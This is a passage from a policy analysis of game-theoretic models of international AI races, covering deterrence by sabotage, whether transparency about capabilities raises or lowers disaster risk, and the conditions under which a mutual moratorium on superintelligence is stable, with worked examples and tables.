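An ambiguous trigger also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a country 100 units of harm, and sabotage would certainly stop the rival's project but carry 20 units of expected harm from retaliation. The country should act once it estimates a 20 per cent chance that the project would otherwise succeed. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a project that was going to fail anyway. If covert sabotage reduced the expected harm from retaliation to 2 units, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. Sabotage that carries less risk is a more credible threat, but it also leads to more attacks on projects that would have failed.

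Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could cause premature attacks, but see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence. They suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' models. This argument is reasonable if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less persuasive if it is a pause with inspections, which would give countries fewer reasons to attack.

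The balance could also change as projects become better protected. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on threatening to strike them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But the same security also protects against theft, so a country that followed this advice would leave its best models exposed to thieves.

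How much a country would lose if its rival reached superintelligence first is also uncertain. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and doubt that either could gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. A smaller expected loss would mean fewer attacks. In the example, if the victim lost 40 instead of 100 from its rival's dominance, it would not attack until the chance of that dominance reached 50 per cent. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a country quick to attack in a crisis.

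### Knowing who is ahead

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether a dangerous race becomes safer when monitoring, which is meant to calm rivals, also lets them see who is winning. In their model, two countries each have a fixed capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A country's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus a measure of the countries' enmity to the loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to both.

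The results are clearest in the extreme case where the better-performing country always wins. The table applies the formulas for this case with an enmity of 0.9.

| Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Risk of disaster if both know both capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 89% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 89% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0% | 47% |

When the countries know they are close in capability, each cuts corners because a little more speed could decide the race. When they know they are far apart, the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If each knows only its own capability, a strong country feels safe and a weak one takes risks, however capable its rival is.

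If every capability between 0 and 3 is equally likely, the average risk is 27 per cent when capabilities are public and 13 per cent when they are private. Public information becomes safer than private information when luck plays a larger part, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens once a lead of 0.1 in performance wins less than about 65 per cent of the time. The risk is never lower when capabilities are private than when countries do not know even their own capability.

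Cold War cases illustrate how both secrecy and openness can intensify a race. Secrecy made the missile race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had found out that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, yet the US arsenal grew to more than 1,000 by 1965. With Sputnik, the Soviet Union openly showed what it could do, and the United States sped up its own satellite project.

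For AI, the safety of openness depends on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a technology is a new version of an existing one, which could describe many new AI models. Openness would be safer if nobody could foresee breakthroughs.

These results seem to conflict with those of Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to pace. The results differ because the players can do different things with the information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each country chooses its safety level only once. It can therefore use information about its rival to judge how hard to race, which is the main danger of transparency, but not to respond to a breach, which is the main benefit.

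Whether the loser's work is dangerous also matters. In a version where both countries' safety levels count equally and neither knows its own capability, each chooses only 55 per cent as much safety as before at the same enmity of 0.9, unless safety reaches its maximum of 1. Each country still loses the full amount of speed from its own caution, while its rival's carelessness can ruin the result.

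A leader might instead reward its rival for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some gaps in capability. The two countries would then have to know roughly how far apart they were to rely on it.

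### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when two self-interested countries would both pause work on superintelligence. Each country chooses once whether to race or pause. If a country races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk from its own work but slows it down. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad, compared with losing, as a safe win is good.

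When the countries are equal and chance plays a small part, neither wants to break a mutual pause if C is at least 1.59. But if one country races, the other prefers to race too unless C is above 8.86. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A known gap makes a pause harder to sustain, because the follower has more to gain by breaking it. If the gap is 0.2, the follower's chance of winning is 12 per cent if both pause and 38 per cent if it races alone. It will keep to the pause only if C is at least 3.56. The leader is so likely to win that if C is above 1.35, it will pause whatever the follower does. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races.

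The follower would be less tempted if losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, which would lower its threshold from 3.56 to 2.19. The threshold would also fall if the countries were less certain that anyone could build superintelligence, which the model treats as a larger role for chance. Doubling that uncertainty would lower it to 1.57.

The model leaves out uncertainty about who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that this uncertainty would make a moratorium stable in more cases, and their formulas allow a simple test. Suppose one country is ahead by 0.2, but neither knows which one, so each thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower.

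| What the countries know | Both pausing is stable if C is at least | Both racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| They are equal | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| One is ahead by 0.2, and both know which | 3.56 | 1.35 |
| One is ahead by 0.2, and neither knows which | 0.72 | 2.03 |

The conjecture holds in this example. No country knows that it is the follower, so none has the follower's strong reason to race. Racing alone also helps a country less than it would if the two were level. It raises the country's chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent, rather than to 82 per cent, because the hidden gap has often already decided the race.

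Some of the model's assumptions favor a moratorium. Even when both countries pause, one of them still wins the prize, so the pause is closer to a slow and careful race than to a ban. Each country also chooses only once, so neither can agree to pause and later resume in secret. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see a loss of control as more damaging, and cite polls, expert warnings and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. These show growing concern, but they can't be used to determine whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or to 4.

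The last two rows of the table also suggest that a verification system should report only whether each side is complying, as the missile sensor did. A country needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the pause, but if it also learns that it is behind, it may gain a reason to break the pause itself. Reporting only compliance would avoid giving it that reason and would also protect military secrets.
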